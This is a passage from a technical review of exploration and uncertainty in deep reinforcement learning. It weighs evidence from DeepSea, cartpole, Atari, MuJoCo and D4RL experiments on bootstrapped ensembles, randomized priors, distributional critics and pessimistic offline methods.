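So random transitions did not stop bootstrapped DQN from exploring in this small problem. But the experiment did not repeat the comparison of action rules on the same network, and its ε-greedy agent also used a table. The result is evidence that the method as a whole tolerates noise, but it does not show that the spread of its value estimates separates noise from ignorance.

### DeepSea: changing the prior

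Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer used a grid that avoids the chain's weakness. The environment, now usually called DeepSea, has N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Which of its two actions moves it right varies at random from cell to cell but stays fixed throughout training. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the total reward, and only an agent that goes right at every step reaches the reward of 1 in the bottom corner. That policy earns a total of 0.99, and every other policy earns zero or less.

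Random actions reach the corner with probability 2^(−N). For N = 50 that means about 10¹⁵ episodes on average. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues work out how other kinds of exploration would do in a variant where the corner holds either treasure or a bomb, with equal chance:

| Kind of exploration | Expected episodes to learn |
|---|---|
| Greedy, with no exploration | Never learns |
| Seeks only immediate information | Never learns |
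| Mostly greedy, with random deviations | Grows as 2^N |
| Optimistic about the corner | At most N |
| Samples a belief about the corner each episode | At most about 2N |

The second row shows why it is not enough for an agent to seek information only from its next step. Once the agent knows which action moves it right from the first cell, taking that action incurs a penalty and teaches it nothing immediately. The benefit comes only later, in the cells it can then reach.

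In their 2018 experiments, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer varied the prior and kept the action rule fixed, with the agent following one ensemble member in each episode. They compared three bootstrapped ensembles of 20 members each: one with no prior, one with a penalty for moving the weights away from their random starting values, and one with additive prior functions. The grids ranged from N = 5 to N = 60, with five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes.

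All three methods learned much faster than ε-greedy, but only the ensemble with additive priors could handle large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the grid size, so doubling the size from 30 to 60 multiplies learning time by about eight. With random actions, the same doubling multiplies learning time by about a billion. The weight penalty made almost no difference at any strength.

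An agent counted as having learned once its average regret fell below 0.9 per episode. An agent that never reaches the corner averages 0.99, so passing the threshold requires success in only about one in eleven of the episodes so far. The experiment therefore measures how long an agent takes to find the reward more than how reliably it returns to it.

Other ways of exploring also did badly. Dropout and NoisyNet, which learns how much noise to add to a network's weights, did not scale even after tuning. A bonus of β/√n for states visited n times did much worse than the ensemble with priors at every β, even though the agent had the true counts, which are about as good a measure of uncertainty as possible in a deterministic grid. The researchers suggest that such bonuses pass uncertainty back through many steps inefficiently.

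### How an overvalued state draws the agent in

Suppose the agent reaches a new cell ten moves along the diagonal of a 50-by-50 grid. Nineteen ensemble members put the value of the best action there at zero or below, but one member's prior puts it at 0.3. With γ = 0.99, training passes this estimate back one step at a time. That member's value for the move into the cell becomes about 0.297, and its value for the first move from the start becomes about 0.27, after the small costs of moving right. If its value for turning left is zero, moving right now has the higher value at each of the ten steps.

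The agent draws this member once in twenty episodes on average. When it does, it goes to the cell, tries an action there and trains on the result. If nothing valuable follows, the overestimate shrinks. If the next cell is also new, some member may overvalue it, and the process repeats.

If each ensemble member independently has a one in ten chance of overvaluing a new cell enough to make the agent visit it, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five members, 88% with 20 and 99% with 40. Real members are not independent, but the returns from adding more diminish in a similar way. On a 25-by-25 grid, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 40 members over 20 seeds and found that the gains levelled off at about 20 members.

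Ensemble members that undervalue the new cell don't help send the agent there. A prior that made every member equally optimistic would also send the agent to new cells, even though the members wouldn't disagree. The benefit of larger ensembles suggests that variety matters too, but the comparison of priors doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of optimism.

### What happens when DeepSea is noisy

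The standard DeepSea environment is deterministic, so all uncertainty about it is epistemic. An agent could solve it using an uncertainty estimate that would fail to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise in a stochastic environment.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues tested RLSVI with linear value functions on a 20-by-20 grid, with and without noise in the observed rewards. The reward noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the treasure's reward. In the noiseless grid, the agent did best with little or no noise added to its training data. In the noisy grid, adding too little led some runs to settle early on a policy that never opened the chest, and adding too much slowed learning. Bootstrap resampling did about as well as the best fixed amount of added noise in both grids, and it did not require knowing how noisy the rewards were. So the agent has to allow for aleatoric noise to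 get its epistemic uncertainty right, and a deep ensemble trained on unaltered data does not allow for it.

DeepSea also became part of a standard set of tests, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019). The suite runs it at sizes from 10 to 50 for 10,000 episodes each, and scores an agent by the share of runs in which its average regret falls below 0.9 sooner than it would with random exploration. Bootstrapped DQN did well, but the other two baseline agents, DQN and an actor-critic without an uncertainty head, did not. The suite deliberately measures only behaviour so that it can test any algorithm. A high score therefore cannot show that the spread of an agent's value estimates tracks how much it has yet to learn.

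The suite has a stochastic DeepSea, in which a move goes wrong with probability 1/N. With this risk at each of 50 steps, even a perfect policy reaches the corner in only about 36% of episodes. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) reports that bootstrapped DQN performed much worse on this version, and that Successor Uncertainties, which also samples value functions, failed badly. Only the paper's own method, TDU, which adds an exploration bonus, came close to the best possible result on both the deterministic and stochastic versions. TDU too relied on prior functions, even when the bonus was large.

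This result is less encouraging than the one from the stochastic chain, and probably more informative, since the grid is a harder test of deep exploration. It still does not show why performance fell. Bad transitions make the treasure rarer and values noisier, so an agent could do worse without mistaking noise for a lack of knowledge. The suite's overall exploration score hides the difference between the two versions of DeepSea because it combines them with a cartpole task, for 62 variations in total. Schmitt and colleagues report competitive results across the suite for their single-network agent, which also solved a 30-by-30 DeepSea.

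### Cartpole and the scale of the prior

The agent could use a table in DeepSea, where a cell has no useful resemblance to its neighbours, but not in the cartpole swing-up task. In this task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent must move the cart to swing the pole up and then balance it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer made the reward sparse by giving the agent 1 per step only while the pole is nearly upright and nearly still and the cart is close to the centre. Moving the cart carries a penalty of 0.1, so for an agent that has not yet found the reward, staying still is the best choice based on its experience so far.

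Only the ensemble with prior functions learned the task. An ensemble without priors, DQN with random actions, and D4PG (a continuous-control algorithm with a distributional critic) never achieved a positive total. D4PG's failure is consistent with the idea that the spread of returns does not guide exploration, but D4PG differs from the ensemble in too many other ways to confirm this.

The more controlled experiment varied only the scale of the prior, the number β that multiplies each fixed random network:

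Q_k = f_k + β · p_k

When β, the scale of the random prior function, was small, the agents soon settled on staying still and earned no reward. When β was large, they learned more slowly because training had to cancel a larger random function, though the researchers expected them to succeed eventually. The same pattern appeared in DeepSea, where the researchers used β = 10. Since the network, the ensemble and the action rule all stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the prior causes the exploration. Because the results depend on β, the designer has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

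A prior is not enough by itself. In an earlier version of the task, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues found that a 20-member ensemble of two-layer networks learned a nearly optimal policy, while linear and one-layer value functions failed. DQN stayed motionless no matter how slowly the researchers reduced its rate of random actions.

### DEVOTE: three ways the estimate fails

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) examine why agents of this kind work in some environments but not others. They identify three failures, propose a remedy for each and combine the remedies in an agent called DEVOTE.

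In one experiment, networks were trained on points from a curve, grouped in three tight clusters of 50. Both a plain ensemble and an ensemble with ordinary random networks as priors gave low uncertainty estimates in the gaps between clusters, even though their predictions there were wrong. The random networks were nearly straight lines over that range. Two points determine a straight line, so training that cancelled the priors at the clusters also cancelled them in the gaps.

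DEVOTE's priors are sums of cosine waves with random frequencies. A length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their prior values are nearly unrelated. When ℓ is short, cancelling the prior at the clusters gives little information about the gaps between them, so the gaps remain uncertain.

On eight standard regression datasets, the researchers measured how often an unfamiliar, badly predicted input received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where chance is 0.5. The cosine priors scored 0.84 at the best length scale, the ordinary priors 0.75, and the plain ensemble, which trained on resampled data, 0.73. Although the priors were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the plain ensemble's uncertainty had the highest correlation with the size of the errors, 0.30 against 0.18 for both kinds of prior.

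**The prior leaks into the targets as reward noise.** If a member's value is f + g, where g is the fixed prior, ordinary temporal-difference training teaches f as though the reward were

r + γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and g is 2 now and −1 at the next step, the network f trains on a reward of −2.9. If f learned perfectly, the extra terms would cancel along a path, as the invented rewards in UVU do. A real network fits them imperfectly, and the errors carry over into the estimates for earlier states.

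The remedy, called temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, splits the trainable part into three networks with separate targets:

| Network | Target |
|---|---|
| Base value b | r + γ · b(s′, a′) |
| Corrector c | −g(s, a) |
| Residual value v | γ · (g + c + v)(s′, a′) |

The base network never trains on the prior, g. The corrector, c, cancels the prior wherever there are data, and the remainder, g + c, is the local uncertainty. The residual network passes that remainder back to earlier states.

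To test this separately from exploration, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained cartpole policy and trained only the critics. With TUD, the uncertainty estimates distinguished familiar from unfamiliar states better and tracked the true value error more closely at every length scale. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, these improvements appeared only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Both methods still predicted values poorly in some rarely visited states.

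The final agent passes back the absolute value of g + c so that positive and negative remainders cannot cancel, which makes the signal deliberately optimistic. The signal does not include rewards, so it now measures how much unfamiliar territory the agent can reach. The researchers acknowledge that this is close to what random network distillation (RND) measures. As with UVU, noisy rewards cannot inflate the signal directly, but it can be too low where the agent has only a few observations.

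**The networks lose the ability to adapt.** As the agent explores, the unfamiliar region moves, so the exploration target keeps changing. Deep networks trained for a long time on changing targets can become hard to retrain, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the share of nearly inactive units grew and the agent eventually stopped finding new places. In one run it never left the first corridor, although the other was unexplored.

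DEVOTE periodically mixes new random weights into the residual network and the exploration actor:

new weights = (1 − λ) · old weights + λ · random weights

The base critic keeps its weights, so the agent does not forget the task. Across five values of λ from 0 to 0.75, stronger resets gave better coverage of the maze. Moderate resets removed nearly all the inactive units but still left parts of the maze unexplored, so inactive units do not fully explain the incomplete coverage.

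### How DEVOTE performed

DEVOTE trains one actor to maximise the base value and another to maximise the base value plus the uncertainty bonus. The second actor chooses every action during training. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the agent in five environments with five seeds each. The first three had no reward, and the agent was scored on the share of possible states it visited.

| Environment | Training steps | Result for DEVOTE |
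|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 50 by 50 | 500,000 | Equal to the best baseline |
| Spiral PointMaze, a point moving through a maze | 5 million | Highest coverage |
| Cheetah | 5 million | Highest coverage |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot that must go around a wall | 40 million | Highest return |
| PickAndPlace, a robot arm moving a cube to a target | 40 million | Highest return |

The baselines were less consistent. RND helped in DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in PointMaze. It was the only baseline to solve AntMaze, yet in PickAndPlace it moved the cube to fewer positions than plain soft actor-critic. Thompson sampling with randomized priors did well in PointMaze but helped little elsewhere.

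That last result is surprising for DeepSea, where the same idea worked so well in 2018, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. The newer one used actor-critic agents, removed the reward and measured coverage instead of the time to find the corner. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also chose DEVOTE's length scale separately for each environment, from four candidates, after a preliminary test of exploration performance. They do not describe a similar search for the scale of the priors in Thompson sampling, although the 2018 results depended heavily on that scale. The comparison suggests that randomized priors are fragile, but it does not show that a bonus is a better action rule than sampling.

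Ablations that remove one component of DEVOTE at a time are more informative about causes. TUD learning improved coverage in all three reward-free environments. Resets mattered most in PointMaze, where the unexplored region keeps moving along the spiral. In Cheetah, the cosine prior and the way uncertainty passed between states mattered more. The best length scale was 1 in PointMaze and 7.5 in Cheetah. In DeepSea, the choice of prior made little difference, because with a one-hot encoding nearly any random function takes a different value in every cell. A prior that succeeds in DeepSea may therefore fail in an environment where similar states have similar encodings.

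AntMaze and PickAndPlace are larger than the chain but contain the same trap. The ant earns reward for moving toward a goal behind a wall, and the arm earns reward for lifting the cube but gets no hint about where to take it. In both, an agent that follows the nearby rewards gets stuck. These experiments show that the action rule, the prior and the way uncertainty passes between states can determine whether an agent escapes such a trap, but they don't measure how often other tasks contain one. Osband, Blundell and colleagues noted that in many Atari games small rewards always lie on the path to the best policy, which may be why agents that explore at random do so well there.

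## Online benchmarks: how much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The most common online benchmarks are Atari 2600 video games and simulated robots, where the agent learns from its own experience. Most standard benchmarks require less exploration than DeepSea, where an agent that does not explore deeply almost never finds the reward. An agent with an ensemble or a distributional critic may therefore do well on them for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty.

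### Bootstrapped DQN on 49 Atari games

Osband, Blundell and colleagues trained bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game. Their baseline was Double DQN, which picks the best next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the delayed copy to reduce overestimation. Bootstrapped DQN used the same update and reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average, but its best scores were no better overall. Each method had the higher best score in 24 games, and they tied in Pong.

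The advantage was therefore mostly in the speed of learning. To compare this with earlier work on exploration, the researchers used AUC-20, a normalised measure of the total reward over the first 20 million frames, averaged over 14 games:

| Agent | AUC-20 |
|---|---|
| DQN, from an earlier paper by another group | 0.29 |
| That group's best exploration method | 0.37 |
| DQN, the researchers' own version | 0.35 |
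| Bootstrapped DQN, as run on the 49 games | 0.41 |
| Bootstrapped DQN without gradient rescaling | 0.62 |

The main text compares 0.62 with 0.29, but those two agents differ in more than how they explore. With the researchers' own DQN as the baseline and the version of bootstrapped DQN that they ran on all 49 games, the comparison is 0.41 with 0.35. (The 14 scores they list for bootstrapped DQN actually average 0.44.)

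The rise from 0.41 to 0.62 comes from how the heads train the layers they share. Ten heads send ten gradients into those layers, which acts much like a higher learning rate. Dividing the gradients by ten removes this effect, and doing so improved final scores but slowed early learning. In Bank Heist, for example, bootstrapped DQN scored 0.09 with the division and 0.77 without it, while DQN scored 0.06. Both bootstrapped versions had the same number of heads and the same action rule, so rescaling the gradients made a bigger difference than adding the ensemble.

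The bootstrap masks made hardly any difference on Atari, so the final version omitted them. Osband, Blundell and colleagues call this result strange and suggest two explanations besides the heads' different starting weights and separate targets. The first is that DQN's policy changes slowly, so heads that each miss half of the data may still end up with much the same experience. The second is that the Atari games they used are deterministic, so seeing a transition once shows what will always follow.

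If that last explanation is right, an ensemble could do well on these games even if its uncertainty estimates mixed up randomness with lack of knowledge, which is also a limitation of the standard DeepSea.

### Montezuma's Revenge

An agent can explore well enough to find a reward and still fail to learn how to get it again. In Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards, DQN never found one in 200 million frames. Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from the experience. Its best evaluation score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human. In Frostbite, bootstrapped DQN reached the second level much faster than DQN, but unstable training then made its performance collapse.

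Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer returned to Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 with randomized prior functions. They built on a stronger DQN, ran many copies of the agent in parallel to collect experience, and varied the prior's scale β. They found that the prior could be critical to successful exploration, as it was in DeepSea and cartpole. This is useful evidence that the prior's effect also occurs in a game with complex images, but it comes from three seeds on one game, which they chose because its rewards are so rare.

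### Voting without exploring

Osband, Blundell and colleagues let one head at a time explore during training but evaluated the agent by a majority vote among the heads. They noticed that the vote could often outperform every individual head. A high score might therefore come from better exploration or from the voting.

In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained bootstrapped DQN with ten members on 55 Atari games, using five seeds. They evaluated the same trained networks both by majority vote and by drawing a single member for each episode, as the agent does in training. They compared both results with a single Double DQN agent that had the same amount of experience.

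In most games, the ensemble's individual members did worse than the single Double DQN agent. This was true even in most of the games where the members' combined vote beat that agent. So in those games, most of the ensemble's advantage came from voting, which has little to do with exploration.

A simple calculation shows how much voting can help. Suppose ten members choose between two actions, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, picks it 90% of the time. Real members would gain less because they share some of their mistakes. But the calculation does not depend on how the members collected their data. The vote does not treat disagreement as uncertainty either, because the agent takes the same action whether the members split ten to none or six to four.

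The results for simulated robots were similar. Lin and colleagues trained ensembles of soft actor-critic agents on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 30 seeds. Individual members did worse than an agent trained alone on three of the four tasks. Averaging the members' actions, which replaces voting when actions are continuous, fully made up for the deficit on Walker2d.

These experiments used a replay buffer of 200,000 steps instead of the usual million because the problem is easier to see with a small buffer. A larger buffer reduced the gap on the Humanoid and Walker tasks, but a gap remained on Ant. Most of the gap also remained in the four Atari games where the researchers tried larger buffers.

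### The tandem experiment

An ensemble member performs worse than the lone agent, even though its network is the same size and it trains on the same amount of data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on data from other members. Each of ten members generates only a tenth of its training data, and the other members' policies may choose different actions. If one member overvalues an action that the others rarely take, the shared data contain little that would correct the error.

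To test this, the researchers trained pairs of Double DQN agents. In each pair, an active agent played about 90% of the episodes and a passive agent played the other 10%. Both trained on the same batches of data, so the range of situations in the data could not explain any difference between them. The passive agent did much worse than the active one. This gap was about as large as the gap between Double DQN and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

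Each agent can be viewed as an ensemble of ten. Double DQN has ten identical members, the tandem pair has nine identical members and one different one, and bootstrapped DQN has ten different members. The different member of the tandem pair performs about as badly as the members of bootstrapped DQN, so learning mostly from data generated by other members is enough to explain the drop in performance.

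Lin and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Drawing at least half of each member's training data from its own episodes did not help.
- Switching members at every step instead of every episode did not help either.
- Using QR-DQN agents as members left a large gap between the ensemble and a lone QR-DQN agent.
- Smaller ensembles and shared layers made the individual members better, but the members then voted more alike, so voting helped less.

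The original bootstrapped DQN's heads shared all their image-processing layers, but the main experiments of Lin and colleagues used ten separate networks. Those experiments therefore probably overstate how much the performance of the original agent's heads suffered. When the researchers shared three layers, the members did better individually, but their vote did no better than it had with separate networks.

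The paper's most successful remedy keeps the networks separate and gives each one extra outputs that learn the other members' value functions. On Humanoid, with the small buffer, this reduced the gap between a lone agent and an individual ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. Combined with voting or averaging, it also gave the best overall results on both Atari and MuJoCo. The extra outputs are meant to improve the features each network learns and never choose actions, so this gain isn't evidence for a better uncertainty estimate.

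Exploration by the ensemble may still have helped. Each member of bootstrapped DQN generates a tenth of its own training data, as does the passive agent in a tandem pair, but the member's remaining data come from nine different policies instead of one. Learning from more policies should be harder, yet the members did better than the passive agent. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider coverage of states and actions is probably very beneficial, and that the difficulty of learning from other members' data hides the benefit. They leave a rigorous test of this to later work.

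An ensemble can improve coverage even if its members' disagreement doesn't track what they have yet to learn, because ten policies that differ for any reason will usually visit more states than one.

### Distributional critics: the loss or the distribution?

Distributional critics also score well on Atari, although the agents usually act on the mean. C51 differs from DQN mainly in predicting a return distribution and in training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of a regression loss such as squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, separated these two differences using HL-Gauss, which keeps C51's fixed list of returns and cross-entropy loss but does not model the return distribution.

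HL-Gauss starts from an ordinary temporal-difference target, which is a single number, and spreads it over nearby returns. Consider again the action whose return is 1 or 10 with equal chance. C51's target puts half of the probability near 1 and half near 10. HL-Gauss instead places a normal curve around the mean, 5.5. If the possible returns are whole numbers and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.75, the target probabilities are:

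| Return | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4% | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 0.4% |

An action that always returned 5.5 would have the same target. The designer chooses the width of the curve, so the width doesn't reflect how returns vary or how much the agent knows.

On 60 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training per game, HL-Gauss outperformed C51, which outperformed DQN with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that the loss may matter more to C51's success than modelling the return distribution does.

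In their other experiments, a network that output probabilities but was trained with squared error did no better than an ordinary one. Two-Hot uses cross-entropy and splits each target between the two nearest returns, so a target of 5.5 becomes half on 5 and half on 6. It did worse than squared error. The best results required both cross-entropy and a target spread over several neighbouring returns.

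Randomness in the environment also mattered. In the main experiments, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new choice. When the researchers switched this off, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well, and both beat C51. HL-Gauss doesn't represent the randomness, but it seems to help in random environments because the network overfits less to noisy targets. It also seems to help with targets that shift as the policy changes. When the researchers trained agents to evaluate the fixed policy that had collected a dataset, most of the advantage over squared error disappeared.

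Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view, that the rest of the distribution is what helps. They split the target distribution into its mean and a remainder μ, and show that the training loss then has two parts:

loss = −log q(mean) + α · H(μ, q)

Here q is the predicted distribution, H is the cross-entropy, and α depends on the remainder's share of the distribution. The first part does roughly what an ordinary critic's loss does. Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage of distributional critics to the second part, which they say acts as a regulariser and encourages exploration.

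The two accounts may be compatible. HL-Gauss also trains the network to match a spread around the mean, but that spread is artificial. If an artificial spread works at least as well as a real one, the regularising effect could exist without depending on any information about returns.

### The same critic with and without the distribution

HL-Gauss and C51 construct their targets differently, so comparing them doesn't completely isolate the effect of modelling returns. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) made a closer comparison in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, using flow-matching critics. Such a critic starts from a random number and moves it in several small steps until it becomes a value estimate. The network learns which way and how far to move the number at each step. Different starting numbers can lead to different estimates, so the critic can represent a distribution.

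The researchers trained one version toward the average of several estimates for the next state, and the other toward a single random estimate, which teaches it the return distribution. The network and its settings were the same in both. They tested the two versions on four simulated robot tasks:

| Task | Success when trained on the mean | Success when trained on the distribution | Variance of the estimates (mean / distribution) |
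|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, humanoid | 52% | 30% | 0.2 / 4.5 |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 86% | 74% | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Moving two cubes | 72% | 72% | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Medium maze, humanoid | 94% | 94% | 0.3 / 2.3 |

The distributional version learned a much wider spread, as intended, and the two versions' average values were close. But learning the distribution never improved the success rate, and lowered it on two tasks. Agrawalla and colleagues attribute the success of flow-matching critics to their step-by-step calculation. Later steps can correct errors made in earlier ones, and the network's features have to change less when the targets move.

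Most of their analysis used fixed datasets. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distributional flow critics remain largely untested in online training, where the return distribution keeps changing. The result may therefore not apply to agents that collect their own data.

Recent agents still use distributional losses. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) trains large critics on many tasks with C51's representation, and rescales the returns so that every task fits the same range. This keeps one task's large rewards from dominating the others, which is useful even if the spread of the predicted returns isn't treated as uncertainty. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares squared error with three distributional losses in soft actor-critic, where the actor again learns only from the mean.

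### Pessimistic targets and optimistic exploration

In continuous control, a common design is an ensemble of just two critics. Both estimate the value of the next action, and the temporal-difference target uses the lower estimate. This method, clipped double Q-learning, is meant to limit overestimation. For any two estimates a and b,

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The lower of two critics' estimates equals their mean minus their standard deviation, so taking it is the same as using the lower confidence bound with λ = 1, even though the designer never sets λ. The higher of the two is the corresponding upper bound.

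Pessimism can interfere with exploration if the actor also learns from the lower of the two critics' estimates. Suppose both critics estimate action A's value at 5, while one estimates action B's at 3 and the other at 9. B has the higher mean, 6, but its lower estimate is 3, so the actor learns to choose A. The agent then rarely tries B and doesn't collect the data that would bring the two estimates of B closer together.

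Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call this pessimistic underexploration. Their agent uses an upper bound to choose what to explore and keeps the lower bound to avoid overestimation. In the example, it would explore toward B, whose upper bound is 9. If B turned out to be worth 7, both critics would move toward 7, and the actor would then choose B even when using the pessimistic estimate.

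Two critics provide little basis for either bound, especially when both train toward the same target. That training, like the shared average target discussed earlier, keeps disagreement about a later state from reaching earlier states, so an optimistic agent would have no reason to head toward the later state.

### Adjusting optimism during training

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best degree of optimism differs between environments and changes during training. Its method, TOP, switches between optimistic and pessimistic value learning as the agent trains. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, using the returns from completed episodes to learn which degree of optimism works best. TOP did better than existing methods with a fixed degree of optimism on a series of continuous-control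 tasks, and it set the state of the art at the time on difficult tasks in which the agent sees only images.

TOP is slow to learn which setting to use because it gets feedback only once per episode. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes estimating the critic's bias after every training step and using that estimate to set the amount of pessimism. On three tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, this worked better than TOP's procedure when the rest of the agent was the same.

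The same paper found that moderate pessimism helped on the Walker and Ant tasks, but the bandit algorithm did not find this setting in the training time it had. The agent apparently learned fastest overall with a different setting from the one that raised returns right away.

These experiments are good evidence that the degree of pessimism affects learning, but weaker evidence that the critics' disagreement contains useful information. Suppose the critics overestimate by 0.5 on average, and the average penalty for disagreement is also 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every target would remove the average bias just as well, without any uncertainty estimate. A researcher could test whether the disagreement itself matters by comparing the usual penalty with a constant one of the same average size.

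Some newer agents combine the minimum with distributional critics. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) trains two such critics and takes its target from whichever predicts the lower mean. If one critic predicts a return of 0 or 12 with equal chance and the other predicts a certain 5, the agent uses the certain 5, because the first critic's mean is 6. This kind of pessimism depends on the difference between the critics' means and takes no separate account of the predicted chance of getting nothing.

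Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates may become less useful as critics improve. A large, well-regularised critic might overestimate less, and taking the minimum would then mostly discourage exploration. Good results from an agent that takes the minimum don't show that the minimum helps, because the same agent might do as well or better without it.

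## Offline datasets: does caution follow uncertainty or distance from the data?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset may avoid an action because it differs from the recorded actions, or because there is too little data to estimate its value. Usually both reasons apply, but not always. Suppose a robot's dataset contains a thousand steps in which it pushed with a force of 5 and one step in which it pushed with a force of 9. An agent that avoids unrecorded actions would avoid a force of 5.2, even though its value is probably easy to estimate from the many steps at 5. An agent that responds to uncertainty would instead avoid a force of 9, because a single trial is too little data to estimate its average result well.

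CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, while ensemble methods are meant to respond to uncertainty. Researchers have mostly compared the two by benchmark scores, which measure how well an agent performs but not what makes it cautious.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the scores come from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its scale puts a random policy at 0 and an expert that learned online at 100:

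score = 100 × (agent's return − random return) / (expert's return − random return)

If the random policy earns 20 and the expert earns 3,220, an agent that earns 1,620 scores 50. An agent that beats the expert scores above 100.

The most widely used datasets, the Gym tasks, come from three simulated robots that have to move forward: halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. Each robot has several datasets:

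- "Random" contains random actions.
- "Medium" comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert.
- "Expert" comes from the expert, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.
- "Medium-replay" contains everything an agent experienced while it trained up to the medium level.
- "Full-replay" contains everything the expert experienced in training.

The AntMaze datasets pose a different problem. They record a four-legged robot running along arbitrary paths through a maze, and the agent must join pieces of different paths to get from one corner to the opposite one. It receives a reward only at the goal.

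The scores are not purely offline results. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) say in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that they follow common practice by tuning settings according to how well the trained agent performs in the true environment. When those settings include the strength of the pessimism, trial and error in that environment partly determines how cautious the agent is.

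### CQL's scores and its predicted values

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with earlier offline methods and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. When a single policy had produced the data, CQL roughly matched or slightly beat the best of these methods. Its large gains came when the data mixed several policies. On a mix of random and expert hopper data, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. In the two largest mazes, it scored about 15 and every other method scored 0.

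Behaviour cloning did about as well as CQL on some datasets, scoring 109.0 on expert hopper data against CQL's 109.9. This fits the earlier point that CQL's loss largely rewards imitation. On a mixed dataset, though, CQL can choose among the good and bad actions instead of copying both, as behaviour cloning does.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether CQL's values were really pessimistic. They subtracted the policy's true discounted return from the average value each method predicted, on three hopper datasets:

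| Dataset | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |
| Mixed (medium-replay) | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

For scale, An and colleagues report an average estimate of 392 for a successful agent on walker2d, so errors in the thousands make the values meaningless. CQL underestimated on all three datasets, as its theorem about average values predicts. But an agent that subtracted the same constant from every value could also pass this test, so the result does not show that CQL lowers a value more when the estimate is worse.

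The ensembles' very poor offline results in these figures may be due to having too few critics. The largest ensemble in the comparison had 20, and hopper turned out to need far more critics than the other robots.

### Hundreds of critics

A year later, An and colleagues ran SAC-N, which relies on the lowest of N critics, with much larger ensembles. On medium hopper data, two critics scored 0.8 and 500 critics scored 100.3. Over 18 Gym datasets, CQL averaged 73.7 in the researchers' own reproduction, SAC-N 84.5, and EDAC, the version that diversifies the critics' gradients, 85.2. Averaging their scores over the three robots shows where the gains came from:

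| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Medium | 56 | 63 | 85 | 87 |
| Medium-replay | 25 | 69 | 81 | 83 |
| Full-replay | 51 | 91 | 94 | 97 |
| Medium-expert | 63 | 100 | 111 | 111 |
| Expert | 103 | 104 | 108 | 111 |

The ensembles' advantage over CQL is largest on medium data, where an agent has to depart from the recorded policy to do well. On expert data, imitating the recorded policy is nearly enough to do well, and the choice of method makes little difference.

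The size of SAC-N's advantage over CQL depends on which CQL score is used. For medium hopper data, Kumar and colleagues list 58.0, while An and colleagues quote 86.6 as the published score but got 61.9 in their own reproduction. SAC-N beats all three, but differences of a few points between papers probably mean little.

SAC-N used 10 critics on halfcheetah, usually 20 on walker2d, and 200 to 500 on hopper. EDAC needed at most 50. The number of critics sets the strength of SAC-N's penalty, so choosing that number for each robot also meant choosing how cautious the agent should be.

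Adding critics to CQL did not produce the same improvement. On medium hopper data, CQL's score fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100. So the benefit of extra critics depends on how the agent uses them.

### Where the critics disagree

An and colleagues trained SAC-N with ten critics on medium halfcheetah data and compared the critics' estimates for actions from the policy that collected the data with their estimates for uniformly random actions. The critics disagreed more about the random actions throughout training, and the penalty on those actions was much larger. Using more critics widened the gap.

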